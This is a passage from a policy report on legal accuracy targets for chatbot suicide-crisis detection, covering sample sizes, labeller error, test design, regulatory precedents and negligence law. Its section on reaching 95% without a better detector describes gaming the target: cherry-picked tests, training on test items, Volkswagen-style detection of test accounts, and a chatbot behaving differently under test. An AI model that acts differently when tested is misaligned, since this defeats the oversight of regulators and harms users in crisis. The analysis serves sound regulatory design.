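It therefore needs 59 crises with no misses, or 299 for a floor of 99%. The rule of three approximates these numbers by dividing three by the largest acceptable miss rate, which gives 60 and 300. The table converts these numbers into random samples, using the 1% base rate from the Ash audit and OpenAI's figures for users and messages.

| Sensitivity to prove | Crises needed, with no misses | Conversations at a 1% base rate | Users at 0.15% | Messages at 0.05% |
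|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 2,900 | 19,300 | 58,000 |
| 95% | 59 | 5,900 | 39,300 | 118,000 |
| 99% | 299 | 29,900 | 199,300 | 598,000 |

The Ash audit's random sample of 600 conversations would have to be about ten times as large to prove a 95% floor. Even then, the regulator might find too few crises, because 5,900 conversations contain the 59 it needs only on average. It would need about 7,200 conversations to have a 95% chance of finding enough. The crises should also come from different people, since 59 messages from the same ten users are weak evidence of how well the system detects crises in anyone else.

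A test that allows no misses often fails good detectors. A detector with a true sensitivity of 99% has only a 55% chance of catching 59 crises in a row. With 208 crises, the regulator can allow five misses at the same level of confidence, and the 99% detector will pass 98% of the time. A detector with a true sensitivity of 97% also deserves to pass, but would do so only about 40% of the time. Raising its chance to 80% would take more than 600 crises.

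If 1% of conversations involve a crisis, finding 208 crises means reading 20,800 conversations. If two clinicians each spend five minutes on every conversation, the work takes about 3,500 hours, or nearly two years for one full-time person. OpenAI or Google could easily pay for that, but a start-up might struggle to, and might not have 208 users in crisis to find.

### Why checking only the flags doesn't work

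It takes less work to review only the conversations that the system flags. This shows what share of the flags are right but can't reveal a missed crisis. Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, a Microsoft study of software that detects risky behaviour by chatbots. They checked flagged replies from real chats by hand, and explain that this let them estimate precision but not recall or how common the behaviour was.

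A regulator that reviews only a sample of unflagged conversations must weight the results correctly, or it will overstate the detector's sensitivity. Suppose a detector with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity screens 100,000 conversations, of which 1,000 involve a crisis. It flags 900 crises and 990 harmless conversations, and misses 100 crises. Clinicians then read all 1,890 flagged conversations and a random 1,000 of the 98,110 unflagged ones, where they can expect to find one missed crisis. A regulator that pooled these reviews without weighting them would conclude that the detector caught 900 of 901 crises, or 99.9%.

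Statisticians call this error verification bias. It arises because clinicians were far more likely to check a crisis that the detector had flagged than one it had missed. The clinicians read only one in every 98 unflagged conversations, so the regulator corrects the bias by counting the one missed crisis they found as 98. The estimated sensitivity then drops to 90%, the true value.

The corrected estimate is right on average but varies widely from sample to sample. In this example, the clinicians have a 36% chance of finding no missed crises, which would give an estimated sensitivity of 100%, and a 19% chance of finding two, which would give 82%. A regulator that took either figure at face value could wrongly pass or penalize a detector because of chance.

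A second detector can help by picking out the conversations most worth reading among those the first detector did not flag. The Ash researchers used their auditing model this way. In the first half of the audit, clinicians read any conversation that the model flagged in at least one of four readings. They found no failures among the 318 conversations flagged only once or twice, so few misses seem to lie just below a stricter threshold of three flags. The researchers adopted that threshold for the second half because the clinicians could not keep up with the false flags.

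The method fails when both detectors miss the same cases. Both may miss a user who uses coded language or makes one vague remark, so the regulator still needs a random sample of the conversations that neither flagged.

### When the clinicians are wrong or disagree

Even a perfect detector can fail a test if the clinicians who label the conversations make mistakes. Suppose a random sample of 10,000 conversations contains 100 crises, and the detector flags exactly those 100. The clinicians also recognise all 100, but they wrongly label 1% of the 9,900 harmless conversations as crises. They therefore record 199 crises, of which the detector flagged 100, so its measured sensitivity is about 50%.

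The effect grows as crises become rarer. The same detector and clinicians would produce a measured sensitivity of 13% at a base rate of 0.15%, but 99% on a test set where half the conversations are crises. An operator could therefore appear to break the law because of errors that would hardly matter in a laboratory test.

The regulator can have a second clinician review every conversation that the first labels a crisis. If their mistakes are unrelated, only about one harmless conversation in the sample will be labeled a crisis by both, and the measured sensitivity rises to 99%. Real clinicians probably misjudge the same ambiguous messages, so the improvement would be smaller.

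Some disagreements aren't mistakes. The table gives chance-corrected agreement, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The studies used different statistics and different cases, so small differences mean little.

| Study | What the clinicians judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Areias and colleagues | Whether a conversation contained a risk | 0.79 |
| Areias and colleagues | Whether a single message did | 0.60 |
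| Areias and colleagues | Whether the chatbot escalated appropriately | 0.43 |
| VERA-MH validation | How safe the chatbot's behaviour was | 0.77 |
| Rein and colleagues | Whether a reply met a written criterion | 0.64 |

Clinicians in the Sword Health study agreed much more on whether a conversation contained a risk than on how well the chatbot handled it. OpenAI's clinicians also judged replies, and their 71% to 77% agreement is not corrected for chance. If half the replies were good, chance would have produced 50% agreement. A law that required 95% of replies to be appropriate would demand more consistency from the software than clinicians show when judging replies.

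Clearer wording can settle some disagreements between clinicians. In DistressBench, clinicians agreed least often, 75.1% of the time, on whether a reply had recognised the crisis. Some wanted the reply to name the user's distress, while others accepted a reply that showed recognition implicitly. A law could specify in one sentence which standard applies. Other disagreements look harder to resolve. When clinicians disagreed in the VERA-MH validation, the most common split was between the best and worst ratings.

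The law would also have to specify how to treat conversations on which the annotators disagree. Areias and colleagues counted a conversation as risky if even one psychologist thought so. When they required a majority instead, the share of flags for harm to others that were correct fell from 84% to 55%, although the software was the same. The results for self-harm hardly changed. Wang and colleagues discarded excerpts on which their annotators couldn't reach a consensus. That is common in research, but it removes the most difficult cases and probably raises every system's score. An operator that tested its system this way could report a higher sensitivity than the system would achieve with real users.

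### Which conversations should the regulator test?

A regulator could test a system on a random sample of real conversations, on real conversations selected because they probably contain a crisis (an enriched sample), or on simulated conversations.

| Basis for the test | What it can show | Main weakness | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | Sensitivity, false alarms and the base rate for actual users | Needs thousands of conversations to find enough crises | The operator, or an auditor with access to private chats |
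| Enriched sample | Sensitivity on the kinds of crisis that the selection method finds | Can't show the base rate or false alarms in ordinary use without weighting | The operator, or an auditor with access to private chats |
| Simulated conversations | How different products handle the same cases | Simulated users may not resemble real ones | Anyone |

Only a random sample can directly support a claim such as "this service catches 95% of its users' crises". It is also the hardest kind of sample to obtain, because strangers must read thousands of private conversations, almost all from people who were never in crisis. Asking for volunteers, as the Ash researchers did, respects privacy but may leave out the users most guarded about what they write.

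Enrichment greatly reduces how much clinicians have to read. In the Ash audit, they found a crisis in almost a quarter of the conversations that the two detectors disagreed about, compared with one in 100 in the random sample. At the higher rate, they could find 59 crises by reading about 250 conversations. But these would all be crises that the auditing model had flagged and the classifier had missed, so the classifier would score zero on them.

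OpenAI's 91% has a similar limitation, because the company picked cases that its models tend to fail. The test is still useful for comparing versions, since the previous GPT-5 scored 77% on it and an easy test might have shown no difference. When Stamatis and colleagues repeated four published safety tests, nearly every model scored close to 100% on two of them.

Tests with simulated users protect privacy, and a regulator can give every company the same cases. Rein and colleagues keep half of their conversations secret so that developers can't train on them. But simulated users are hard to make believable. In the VERA-MH validation, the designers told each simulated user how openly to disclose suicidal thoughts, but clinicians' ratings of openness matched the instruction only 36.5% of the time. A test meant to contain many guarded users may therefore contain few. The clinicians also rated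 the simulated users' way of communicating as only somewhat realistic and said they repeated themselves.

AI graders make simulated tests cheap, but they also make errors. The four graders in that validation caught between 77% and 85% of the behaviour that clinicians considered potentially very harmful, so a regulator relying on one of them would miss roughly a fifth of it. In DistressBench, longer replies tended to score higher. The top model wrote the longest replies, and it fell to seventh place when scores were adjusted for length. Many of the models scored too close together for the test to distinguish them, so which of them passed a mark set in that range would depend partly on luck.

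The most defensible basis for a floor on sensitivity combines the first two methods. Clinicians would read a random sample of all conversations and a larger share of those flagged by any of several detectors, and the regulator would weight each result according to the conversation's chance of being selected. An operator's own clinicians could do most of the reading, with an independent auditor rechecking a portion, so that fewer outsiders see private chats. Simulated tests are more useful just after an update, when it may take months to collect enough real crises to tell whether the new version is worse.

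## What happens when law sets a number to hit?

If a regulator can measure sensitivity and false alarms well enough to enforce a target, companies will have a legal reason to raise their scores. They could do this by detecting more crises or by changing how they produce the score. Lawmakers have used numeric targets in other fields for decades, with some large successes and some notorious failures.

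### The case for a number

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes laws by whether their content is set before or after people act. A speed limit of 60 miles an hour is a rule, because drivers know in advance what it requires. A ban on driving unreasonably fast is a standard, because a court decides afterward what counted as unreasonable. A numeric target is therefore a rule and reasonable care is a standard, although writers on regulation confusingly call numeric targets "performance standards".

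A rule takes more work to write than a standard, because lawmakers must find the right answer in advance. But a standard is harder to apply, since each company has to guess the answer and courts have to work it out again in every case. A rule is therefore worth the extra initial work when the same question comes up often. Every operator faces the question of how many crises a chatbot must catch, and faces it again with every new model. Kaplow treats the level of detail as a separate choice from the one between rules and standards, so a numeric target could set one minimum for hotline messages and another for alerts to parents.

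Telling companies the required number in advance is also fairer. A start-up without a legal department can compare its test results with a requirement of 95%, and two companies with the same results get the same treatment. Parents and clinicians could also compare products, which they can't do now because Anthropic, OpenAI and the makers of Ash report scores from different tests.

A target also leaves companies free to choose their methods. California's AB 1988 would have ruled out detectors that rely on keywords alone. With a numeric target, legislators wouldn't have to decide whether to allow such detectors, because any that missed too many crises would fail to meet it.

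Perhaps the best argument for a target is that it forces operators to measure how many crises they miss, which none of the state laws described earlier requires. An operator that must prove it meets a 95% target has to look for its misses, and some of them will be easy to fix once found.

In *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2017), the legal scholar Cary Coglianese accepts that such rules have theoretical advantages but objects to treating them as a cure-all. He urges regulators to examine how they would enforce each option. A checklist from the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, similarly tells agencies to work out what measurement will cost and plan their compliance tests before they adopt a target.

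### Waiting times in English hospitals

In the early 2000s the British government set targets for English hospitals and ambulance services, published their performance ratings and threatened the jobs of managers who failed. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's measured is what matters*, describe this as combining targets "with an element of terror".

The health policy writer Nicholas Timmins, quoted by LSE, the university where Bevan worked, has "no doubt" that the approach worked, because waits in England came down "sharply and steadily". The evidence is better than usual for a government policy because the United Kingdom has four national health services that were very similar except in how governments ran them, as REF's *Using targets and incentives to improve the quality of public services* explains. *Did "Targets and Terror" Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper and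 colleagues, 2008) compared England with Scotland, which had not adopted the regime, and found that the regime reduced the share of patients with long waits for planned treatment.

Emergency departments had a separate four-hour waiting target. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2018), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, estimated that it shortened the affected patients' waits by about 20 minutes and reduced their mortality by 14%, even though it also distorted some decisions. Doctors admitted more patients to hospital as the deadline approached.

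Other results were worse. Ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Government inspectors found that about a third of the services had "corrected" their times, and some records showed an implausible number of arrivals just within the limit. Services also disagreed about which calls were life-threatening, with some putting under 10% of emergency calls in that category and others over 50%. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside, because the four-hour limit applied only once they came through the door. Managers at Bristol Eye Hospital met a target for new patients by delaying follow-up appointments, and a senior doctor told Parliament that at least 25 patients had lost some vision as a result.

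Bevan and Hood argue that governing by targets assumes that "problems of measurement and gaming do not matter". *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (*BMJ*, 2006) lists four possibilities when an organisation reports that it has met its target. Performance may be good everywhere, or good where it is measured but poor elsewhere. The organisation may have met the target in a way that defeats its purpose, or it may have missed the target and hidden the fact. Neither the government nor the public can tell from the reported figure which of these happened.

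If a chatbot operator reported 95% sensitivity, a regulator would face the same four possibilities. But hospitals had a safeguard that chatbots lack, because a patient who has waited nine months for an operation knows it and can complain. A user whose crisis the software missed may never learn that it should have responded.

### Laboratory samples and diesel cars

American medical laboratories have faced numeric targets since the early 1990s, under rules that implement the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988. An outside organisation sends each laboratory samples with known contents, usually five at a time, three times a year. The laboratory must get four of the five right for most tests, and all of them for blood typing. A laboratory that fails two rounds in a row, or two out of three, can lose permission to perform the test.

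Five samples can't measure a laboratory's accuracy precisely. If each result is independent, a laboratory that is right 60% of the time still passes 34% of rounds. Repeating the test makes up for much of this imprecision. Over three rounds, that laboratory has a 74% chance of failing at least twice, compared with about 0.2% for one that is right 95% of the time. A similar design would suit small chatbot companies, which may not have hundreds of users in crisis to test on. They could take a short test several times a year and face penalties only after repeated failures.

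But the laboratories know which samples are tests. The rules require them to treat these samples like any patient's and forbid them to send them to another laboratory for a second opinion. In an experiment reported in *Crisis in Drug Testing* (Hansen, Caudill and Boone, 1985), the Centers for Disease Control disguised test samples as ordinary patients' samples. The drug-testing laboratories made many errors, and the researchers concluded that laboratories take more care with samples they know are tests.

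Volkswagen automated the same behaviour. Software in its diesel cars used signals such as steering and speed to detect an official emissions test. The cars' nitrogen oxide emissions stayed within the American limit during the test but reached up to 40 times that limit on the road. The company sold about 11 million cars with the software worldwide.

Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by testing cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments. Repeating the official test could not have revealed it. In *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, Coglianese (2015) took the case as a warning about the whole approach. That seems too broad, because emissions limits are also among the great successes of numeric regulation. According to the Environmental Protection Agency, new American cars emit about 99% less of the common pollutants than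 1970 models did.

The European Union responded by keeping its limits and adding a road test in 2017. Road conditions vary more than laboratory conditions, so regulators at first let cars emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road. A crisis detection target might similarly have to be lower if a regulator checks it on real conversations rather than on a fixed set of test cases.

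### Britain's accuracy standards for detection software

The closest precedent for detection software is Britain's Online Safety Act, which lets the communications regulator, Ofcom, order a platform to use accredited technology to find terrorism content or material involving child sexual abuse. To be accredited, the technology must meet "minimum standards of accuracy", which the Act doesn't define. Ofcom's *Technology Notices consultation*, from December 2024, gives 95% precision and 75% recall as an example of what the government could prescribe. It then gives four reasons against prescribing such figures.

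Ofcom wouldn't know at the time of accreditation how a platform would use the tool, and more false alarms are acceptable when human reviewers check every flag than when the tool acts alone. The government would need a separate figure for each combination of technology, harm and setting. A tool with 75% precision on one dataset might also do much worse on another, so a figure means little unless the dataset is specified. Finally, nobody had tested these tools under comparable conditions, so there was no agreement on what level was acceptable. A figure would exclude every tool if it were too high and admit poor ones if it were too low.

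Not all of these reasons apply to chatbots. A chatbot operator runs its own detector on its own service, so a regulator would know exactly how the operator uses it. The figures would also be few enough to manage, perhaps one pair for each kind of response. The dataset problem applies in full. The lack of agreement applies now, but a law could require operators to publish results from a common test for a year or two before anyone chose a minimum.

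As an alternative, Ofcom's consultation proposed basing the threshold on how well similar tools performed on the same data. Under one version, a tool would have to beat the 75th percentile of its competitors on F1, a score that combines precision and recall, and on at least one other measure. Under the other, it would have to come within 10% of the best tool on both. Ofcom illustrated this with seven invented tools, including the two below.

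| Invented tool | Precision | Recall | F1 | 75th-percentile version | Within 10% of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon | 59% | 98% | 73.7 | Fails | Passes |
| Eta | 89% | 65% | 75.1 | Passes | Passes |

The first version would accredit Eta, which misses 35% of the illegal material, and reject Epsilon, which misses 2%. That would be wrong for showing a hotline number, where a miss is worse than a false alarm, because F1 weights the two equally. It might be right for software that deletes people's posts. The percentile also can't work as a duty on every operator, because about three-quarters of detectors would always be below it, however good they became.

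In May 2026 Ofcom advised the government to use neither version. It backed accreditation by audit and rejected mandatory independent testing, as reported in MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026). Under the draft in Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology, Annex 10* (2026), a tool must still score at least 80 out of 100 for its performance metrics, 40 for each other objective, and 60 overall.

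But these scores measure the quality of the developer's evidence. Each answer to Ofcom's questions earns five points if the evidence is robust and comprehensive, one point if it has notable limitations, and otherwise nothing. A developer could reach 80 with robust evidence on three-quarters of the questions and limited evidence on the rest. The developer must report the tool's false-positive rate and show that the tool can detect the material and suits its intended setting, but the draft sets no maximum false-positive rate and no minimum recall. This report classes the draft as a process requirement with a numeric pass mark.

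Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology, Annex 7* (2026) explains part of the reasoning. Even if Ofcom told developers which dataset to use, it would have "no straightforward way to know" whether they had run the test honestly. Ofcom also knew of no regulator in another country that had tried to set accuracy standards for such tools. It had earlier warned that doing the testing itself would be expensive and difficult, and might deter developers from applying for accreditation.

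It is too early to judge the results. As of February 2026, Ofcom had issued no orders under this power, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications presented to Parliament its Annual Report on Notices* (2026), because the standards didn't yet exist. The UK government published them on 4 September in *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026).

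### How effective is a "highly effective" age check?

Ofcom faced a similar choice over age checks. Websites that allow pornography must use "highly effective" methods to keep children out. In January 2025 Ofcom decided not to define "highly effective" with a figure such as 99% accuracy "at this stage", according to SCL's *Ofcom publishes final guidance on age checks to protect children online*. Under Ofcom's *Guidance on highly effective age assurance and other Part 5 duties*, methods should instead be technically accurate, robust, reliable and fair. Daniel Fitter, who leads policy development at Ofcom, said the guidance was meant to leave room for innovation, but that numerical thresholds "may play a role" over time, as quoted in Biometric Update's *Start assessments now and consider age assurance robustness*.

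The Age Verification Providers Association, the trade body for companies that sell age checks, proposed requiring systems to keep out more than 95% of children under 18 and more than 99% of those under 16. It said that without an official figure, the industry would define "highly effective" through its own standards and certificates, according to Biometric Update's *Highly effective age assurance poorly defined in Ofcom consult, says AVPA*. The proposal sets no limit on how many adults a system may turn away, so one that rejected everyone would meet it.

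Leaving the term undefined has drawbacks too. In September 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation into Aylo, the company behind Pornhub. *Aylo’s device-level age checks may not meet ‘highly-effective’ bar* (Burt, 2026) reports that the investigation concerns whether age checks made on the user's device are good enough. Aylo will therefore learn whether its method is lawful only after putting it into use, which is the drawback Kaplow associates with standards. With a numeric target, Aylo would have known what to aim for, although someone would still have to measure how many children got through.

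The question has since become more urgent, because the government plans to ban social media for under-16s. In a letter, *June progress statement*, the technology secretary, Kendall (2026), asked Ofcom to assess what "highly effective" means at 16 without shutting out older teenagers who have no passport or driving licence. Kendall did not ask for a figure in the letter. Ofcom published its answer on 29 October as *Rapid assessment of highly effective age assurance at 16*.

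Age checks are easier to test than crisis detection, because a birth certificate shows the right answer and testers can recruit as many volunteers above and below the age limit as they need. Ofcom was still reluctant in 2025 to set an accuracy figure for age checks, which suggests that a figure for crisis detection would be even harder to defend.

### Ways to reach 95% without a better detector

In the earlier illustration, a service has a million weekly users, 1,500 of them in crisis. Its detector catches 1,200 of these, or 80%, and wrongly flags 1.5% of everyone else. If a new law required a sensitivity of 95%, the operator could build a better detector, but it could also meet the target in easier ways.

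The simplest way to meet a sensitivity target is to lower the detector's threshold, in the extreme case until every user sees a hotline message. A ceiling on false alarms would expose this. If the ceiling were 2%, this detector could catch at most 83% of crises, so the operator would have to improve it. Checking the ceiling takes a regulator little extra work, because any random sample large enough to test sensitivity already contains thousands of people who are not in crisis. The ceiling would mostly hurt users whose messages are vague, since an operator close to the limit will stop flagging them first. American rules for child-resistant packaging already pair two numbers in this way. At least 85% of young children must fail to open the package within five minutes, and at least 90% of older adults must be able to open it.

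The operator could also narrow the definition of a crisis. Suppose 900 of the 1,500 people state their suicidal thoughts explicitly and the other 600 are less direct. The detector catches 96% of the first group but only 56% of the second. If the operator counts only explicit statements, it reports 96% and passes. English ambulance services had similar freedom in deciding which calls were life-threatening.

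To prevent this, the law would have to define a crisis, and clinicians from outside the company would have to apply that definition to conversations the detector had not flagged. Publishing the base rate would also help. In this example it would fall from 0.15% to 0.09%, which might prompt questions, though a service that mostly helps with homework could have a genuinely low rate. Outside clinicians cost money, and a legal definition is slow to change when researchers learn more about how people express distress.

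Even with a fixed definition, the operator may be able to choose its test, and a test made up of explicit statements would give the same 96%. A company closer to the target can also pass by luck. A detector with a true sensitivity of 90% has a 6% chance of scoring 95% or more on a random sample of 100 crises. A company that draws 20 such samples has a 69% chance of at least one score that high, and it can report that one. The remedy is for the regulator to choose the test, or for the company to register it in advance and report every result. A regulator that chooses the test needs its own data. Ofcom's *Annexes 11–14* notes that independent testing would require it to obtain and maintain datasets. For crisis detection, the most useful data are private conversations that few users would want a government agency to hold.

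If the test is public, a company can train its detector on the answers. The detector might then score 100% on the test but catch only 80% of real crises. Hidden test items would reveal the gap, but they are hard to keep hidden. Most chatbots run on the company's own computers, so a regulator has to send its test messages there, and the company can save them. The regulator must then pay clinicians to write new items for every round. Alternatively, it could test a copy of the model on its own computers, if the company were willing to hand over such a valuable asset.

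Hidden test items don't help if the system can detect a test. An operator could copy Volkswagen by sending suspected test accounts to a slower, more expensive model or giving them a lower detection threshold. A chatbot might also behave differently in tests without anyone intending it, because simulated users don't write like real ones. Undercover testers with ordinary accounts would catch crude versions of this at modest cost, although the dispute over ChatGPT's parental alerts shows that a company can argue such accounts were not set up properly.

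Randomly auditing real conversations is the equivalent of road-testing Volkswagen's cars. The auditor picks conversations that have already taken place, so the operator can't change how the system responded. If the system treats test accounts differently, or if the test was easy or memorised, the audit will expose this because the system will score lower on real conversations than on the test. The audit works only if the auditor draws the sample from complete records, and it is by far the most expensive check because clinicians must read so many conversations.

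The operator's last option is to block discussion of suicide. Whenever a user mentions suicidal thoughts, the chatbot gives a hotline number and ends the conversation. Such a system can have high sensitivity and few false alarms, so a problem wouldn't show up in either number. Some would defend this approach, since a chatbot that refuses to discuss suicide can't encourage it. But it cuts people off when they have just disclosed something difficult. They may learn to keep such thoughts to themselves or move to a service that doesn't look for crises at all.

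A regulator could look for blocking by counting how often conversations end immediately after a flag. This is easy to count, but it wouldn't show whether a user left to call the hotline or because they felt rejected. Clinicians could judge the replies, but they often disagree about what makes a good one. Lawmakers would do better to decide in advance whether ending the conversation is an acceptable response.

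The Mercatus Center's checklist suggests large penalties where evasion is likely or would do great harm. If gaming the target saves an operator $10 million a year and auditors have a one-in-five chance of noticing, any fine below $50 million leaves the operator better off gaming it, on average. But very large fines also make blocking the subject more attractive, because it is the safest way to meet the target.

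### When the figure goes out of date

An accuracy limit set by law can stay unchanged for decades. For three decades, American laboratories' results on blood sugar samples generally had to be within 10% of the correct value. Regulators finalised a tighter limit of 8% in 2022, and it took effect in 2025. A limit for chatbots could become outdated sooner, because chatbots change far faster than laboratory equipment.

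A fixed target becomes too easy as detectors improve. Suppose a law requires a sensitivity of 95% with at most 2% false alarms, and a new detector separates users in crisis from other users by four standard deviations instead of three. At 2% false alarms, it could catch 97.4% of the 1,500 people in crisis and miss 39. The law would still allow the operator to miss 75, so the operator could legally save money by switching to a weaker model.

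A target can also become too hard to meet without any change in the software. If a law requires at least half of all flags to be correct, a detector with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity complies when 0.15% of users are in crisis, because 57% of its flags are correct. If the service then attracts many new users who want help with spreadsheets and the crisis rate falls to 0.075%, only 40% of its flags are correct and the operator is breaking the law. Sensitivity can also fall if teenagers adopt slang that the detector doesn't recognize.

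Legislators can reduce the problem by writing the duty into the statute and leaving the figure to a regulator. Britain's Act does this with its accuracy standards, which ministers can replace without amending the Act. Thresholds based on the best current detectors would adjust automatically, but a company may hold back improvements because a better detector this year raises the minimum it must meet next year.

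Someone also has to decide how often to revise the figure. Ofcom's abandoned proposal would have recalculated its thresholds after four years. If a regulator had set a figure for chatbots when ChatGPT launched in November 2022, the first revision on that schedule would have come in November 2026. A chatbot law would need a much shorter cycle, and each revision would require new test cases and more of clinicians' time.

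## What would a duty of reasonable care do instead?

A duty of reasonable care needs no revision schedule, because a court judges each operator by what was feasible when the harm occurred. Using a detector that was good enough in 2024 could be negligent in 2027 without any change in the law. But operators find out exactly what the law required only after somebody has been hurt.

### The four parts of a negligence claim

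American courts enforce reasonable care mainly through negligence law. An injured person, or the family of someone who has died, must show that it is more likely than not that the operator owed the user a duty of care, breached that duty by doing less than a reasonable operator would have done, and thereby caused a kind of harm that courts compensate, such as death or injury.

Suppose a chatbot misses a message about suicide and the user makes an attempt that night. To win a negligence claim, the user would have to show that a reasonable operator would have had a better detector, a lower threshold or a better response, and that this would have changed what happened. The miss alone isn't enough, because a careful operator's detector also misses some crises. A user who comes to no harm has no claim, so most missed crises can't lead to one.

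### Putting a price on the threshold

The best-known test for breach comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone on board. Hand reasoned that an owner must take a precaution when its burden (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L):

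B < P × L

The same test applies to a detection threshold. If 0.15% of weekly users are in crisis, raising the illustrative detector's sensitivity from 90% to 95% catches 75 more crises per million users and adds about 44,800 false alarms, or roughly 600 for each additional crisis caught. The test weighs the burden, which is the harm done by those 600 false alarms, against the loss the operator would prevent by detecting one more crisis. That loss depends on how often people in crisis attempt suicide and how often the response stops them.

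Suppose one in 100 of these users would attempt suicide within days, and a court values the average loss from an attempt at $1 million. The table, whose inputs are all invented, shows how harmful a false alarm could be before the lower threshold stopped being worthwhile.

| Response | Share of attempts it prevents | Loss prevented per extra crisis caught | A reasonable operator lowers the threshold if a false alarm does less harm than |
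|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline message | 2% | $200 | $0.33 |
| Paused conversation | 5% | $500 | $0.83 |
| Alert to a parent | 20% | $2,000 | $3.33 |

A needless hotline banner that the user can dismiss in a second may well do less than 33 cents' worth of harm. Wrongly alerting a parent about a teenager's private chats surely does more than $3.33 worth. On these figures, an operator that stayed at 90% could be negligent with hotline banners but sensible with parental alerts.

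Courts rarely do this arithmetic. Hand wrote two years later that judges can seldom put numbers on these quantities, and juries are usually told only to consider what a reasonably careful person would have done. But a jury that faults an operator for not running at 95% has in effect decided that one more detected crisis is worth at least 600 false alarms, perhaps without hearing that figure.

A trial also makes the precaution look less burdensome than it is. The family's lawyer can point out that showing one more banner to one more user would have been almost no burden, but the operator would have had to lower the threshold for every user. On a service with 800 million weekly users, that change would produce about 36 million more needless banners a week and, on the assumptions above, prevent 12 suicide attempts.

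### When the whole industry is careless

Courts often compare a defendant with its competitors, but they needn't accept common practice as good enough. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm that radio forecasts had predicted. The tugs had no working radio receivers, and few tug owners supplied them at the time. Judge Learned Hand held the owners responsible anyway, writing that an entire industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices."

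An operator with no crisis detection would now have trouble defending itself, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all have some. Industry custom gives much less guidance on how sensitive a detector should be. The large companies don't publish results from a common test, so a family can't easily show that a competitor's detector would have caught the message. *The T.J. Hooper* allows a court to find a whole industry's practice negligent, but the plaintiff must first convince the court that a better detector was available.

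Medicine is different, because courts generally let doctors' own customs define reasonable care. Operators may gain some of the same deference if they persuade judges that crisis detection is a clinical matter. Connecticut's requirement of "clinical best practices" for responses could support that argument.

### Does an operator owe a suicidal user anything?

American law generally doesn't require people to rescue strangers, so an operator whose chatbot fails to notice a crisis can argue that it did nothing and had no duty to help. But if the chatbot encourages suicide, the operator has done something harmful, and the ordinary duty not to injure others probably applies.

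Certain relationships do create a duty to act, as in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned the man and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and he killed her. California's Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect the potential victim when they determine, or under professional standards should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger to someone else.

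Adam's Law requires an operator to act only if it actually "determines" that a threat is imminent. Adding "should have" would close that gap. But California's legislature later narrowed *Tarasoff*, so a therapist is now liable for failing to protect a victim only if the patient has communicated a serious threat against someone identifiable. Lawmakers in effect replaced a judgement about whether the patient was dangerous with one about what the patient expressed, which is also easier for a chatbot to make.

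*Tarasoff* concerned danger to others, and California courts have been more cautious about imposing duties in suicide cases. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), an appeals court held that a psychiatrist had no duty to warn the parents of a suicidal patient, but still owed the patient competent care. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the state's Supreme Court held that pastors who counselled a suicidal young man had no legal duty to refer him to a psychiatrist. The judges worried partly that such a duty would discourage informal counselling.

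A general assistant resembles the pastors more than the psychiatrist because it isn't licensed to treat patients, but the pastors weren't selling a product to hundreds of millions of people. OpenAI is already contesting a similar duty in a case about violence. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's argument that it couldn't have known what the gunman at Florida State University was planning in April 2025 and had no duty to warn anyone.

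An operator can also take on a duty voluntarily. Someone who offers protection must generally provide it with reasonable care if other people rely on it. A parent who stopped checking a teenager's phone because OpenAI promised alerts from ChatGPT would have a stronger claim over a missed alert than a parent who was never offered any. That liability might discourage a cautious company from offering alerts.

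Legislatures can settle the question by statute, as California did when SB 243 gave people a right to sue after an injury. New York's law makes reasonableness part of the duty itself, requiring a protocol to "take reasonable efforts for detecting and addressing suicidal ideation", as quoted by the law firm Epstein Becker Green. The state attorney general enforces that law, so a court could rule on whether a detector is reasonable before anyone has died.

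### The problem of causation

Courts traditionally treated suicide as a free act that broke the causal chain between a defendant's carelessness and the death. They made exceptions where the defendant had custody of the person, as a hospital or jail does, or had caused a mental state in which the person couldn't resist the impulse. Many courts now ask instead whether the suicide was foreseeable. An operator whose records show that its detector flagged a user for suicidal ideation several times will struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen an attempt.

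A family would find it harder to show that detection would have helped. If a hotline message prevents 2% of suicide attempts, 98% of the people who attempted suicide without receiving one would have done so anyway. The family therefore can't show that the missing message more likely than not caused the death, even if the operator was plainly careless. Some states let patients recover damages for a lost chance of survival in medical cases, but California courts have rejected such claims.

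So negligence law gives operators little reason to adopt precautions that rarely work but cost almost nothing, such as a hotline banner. A numeric target avoids this problem because a regulator can enforce it without showing that a particular missed detection led to a particular death. Families have a better chance when they can point to what the chatbot said, and most current lawsuits focus on that.

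### What courts have decided so far

As of early December 2026, no American court appears to have ruled on whether an operator was careless in failing to notice or help a suicidal user, or whether such a failure caused a death. So far, courts have decided only which cases may continue.

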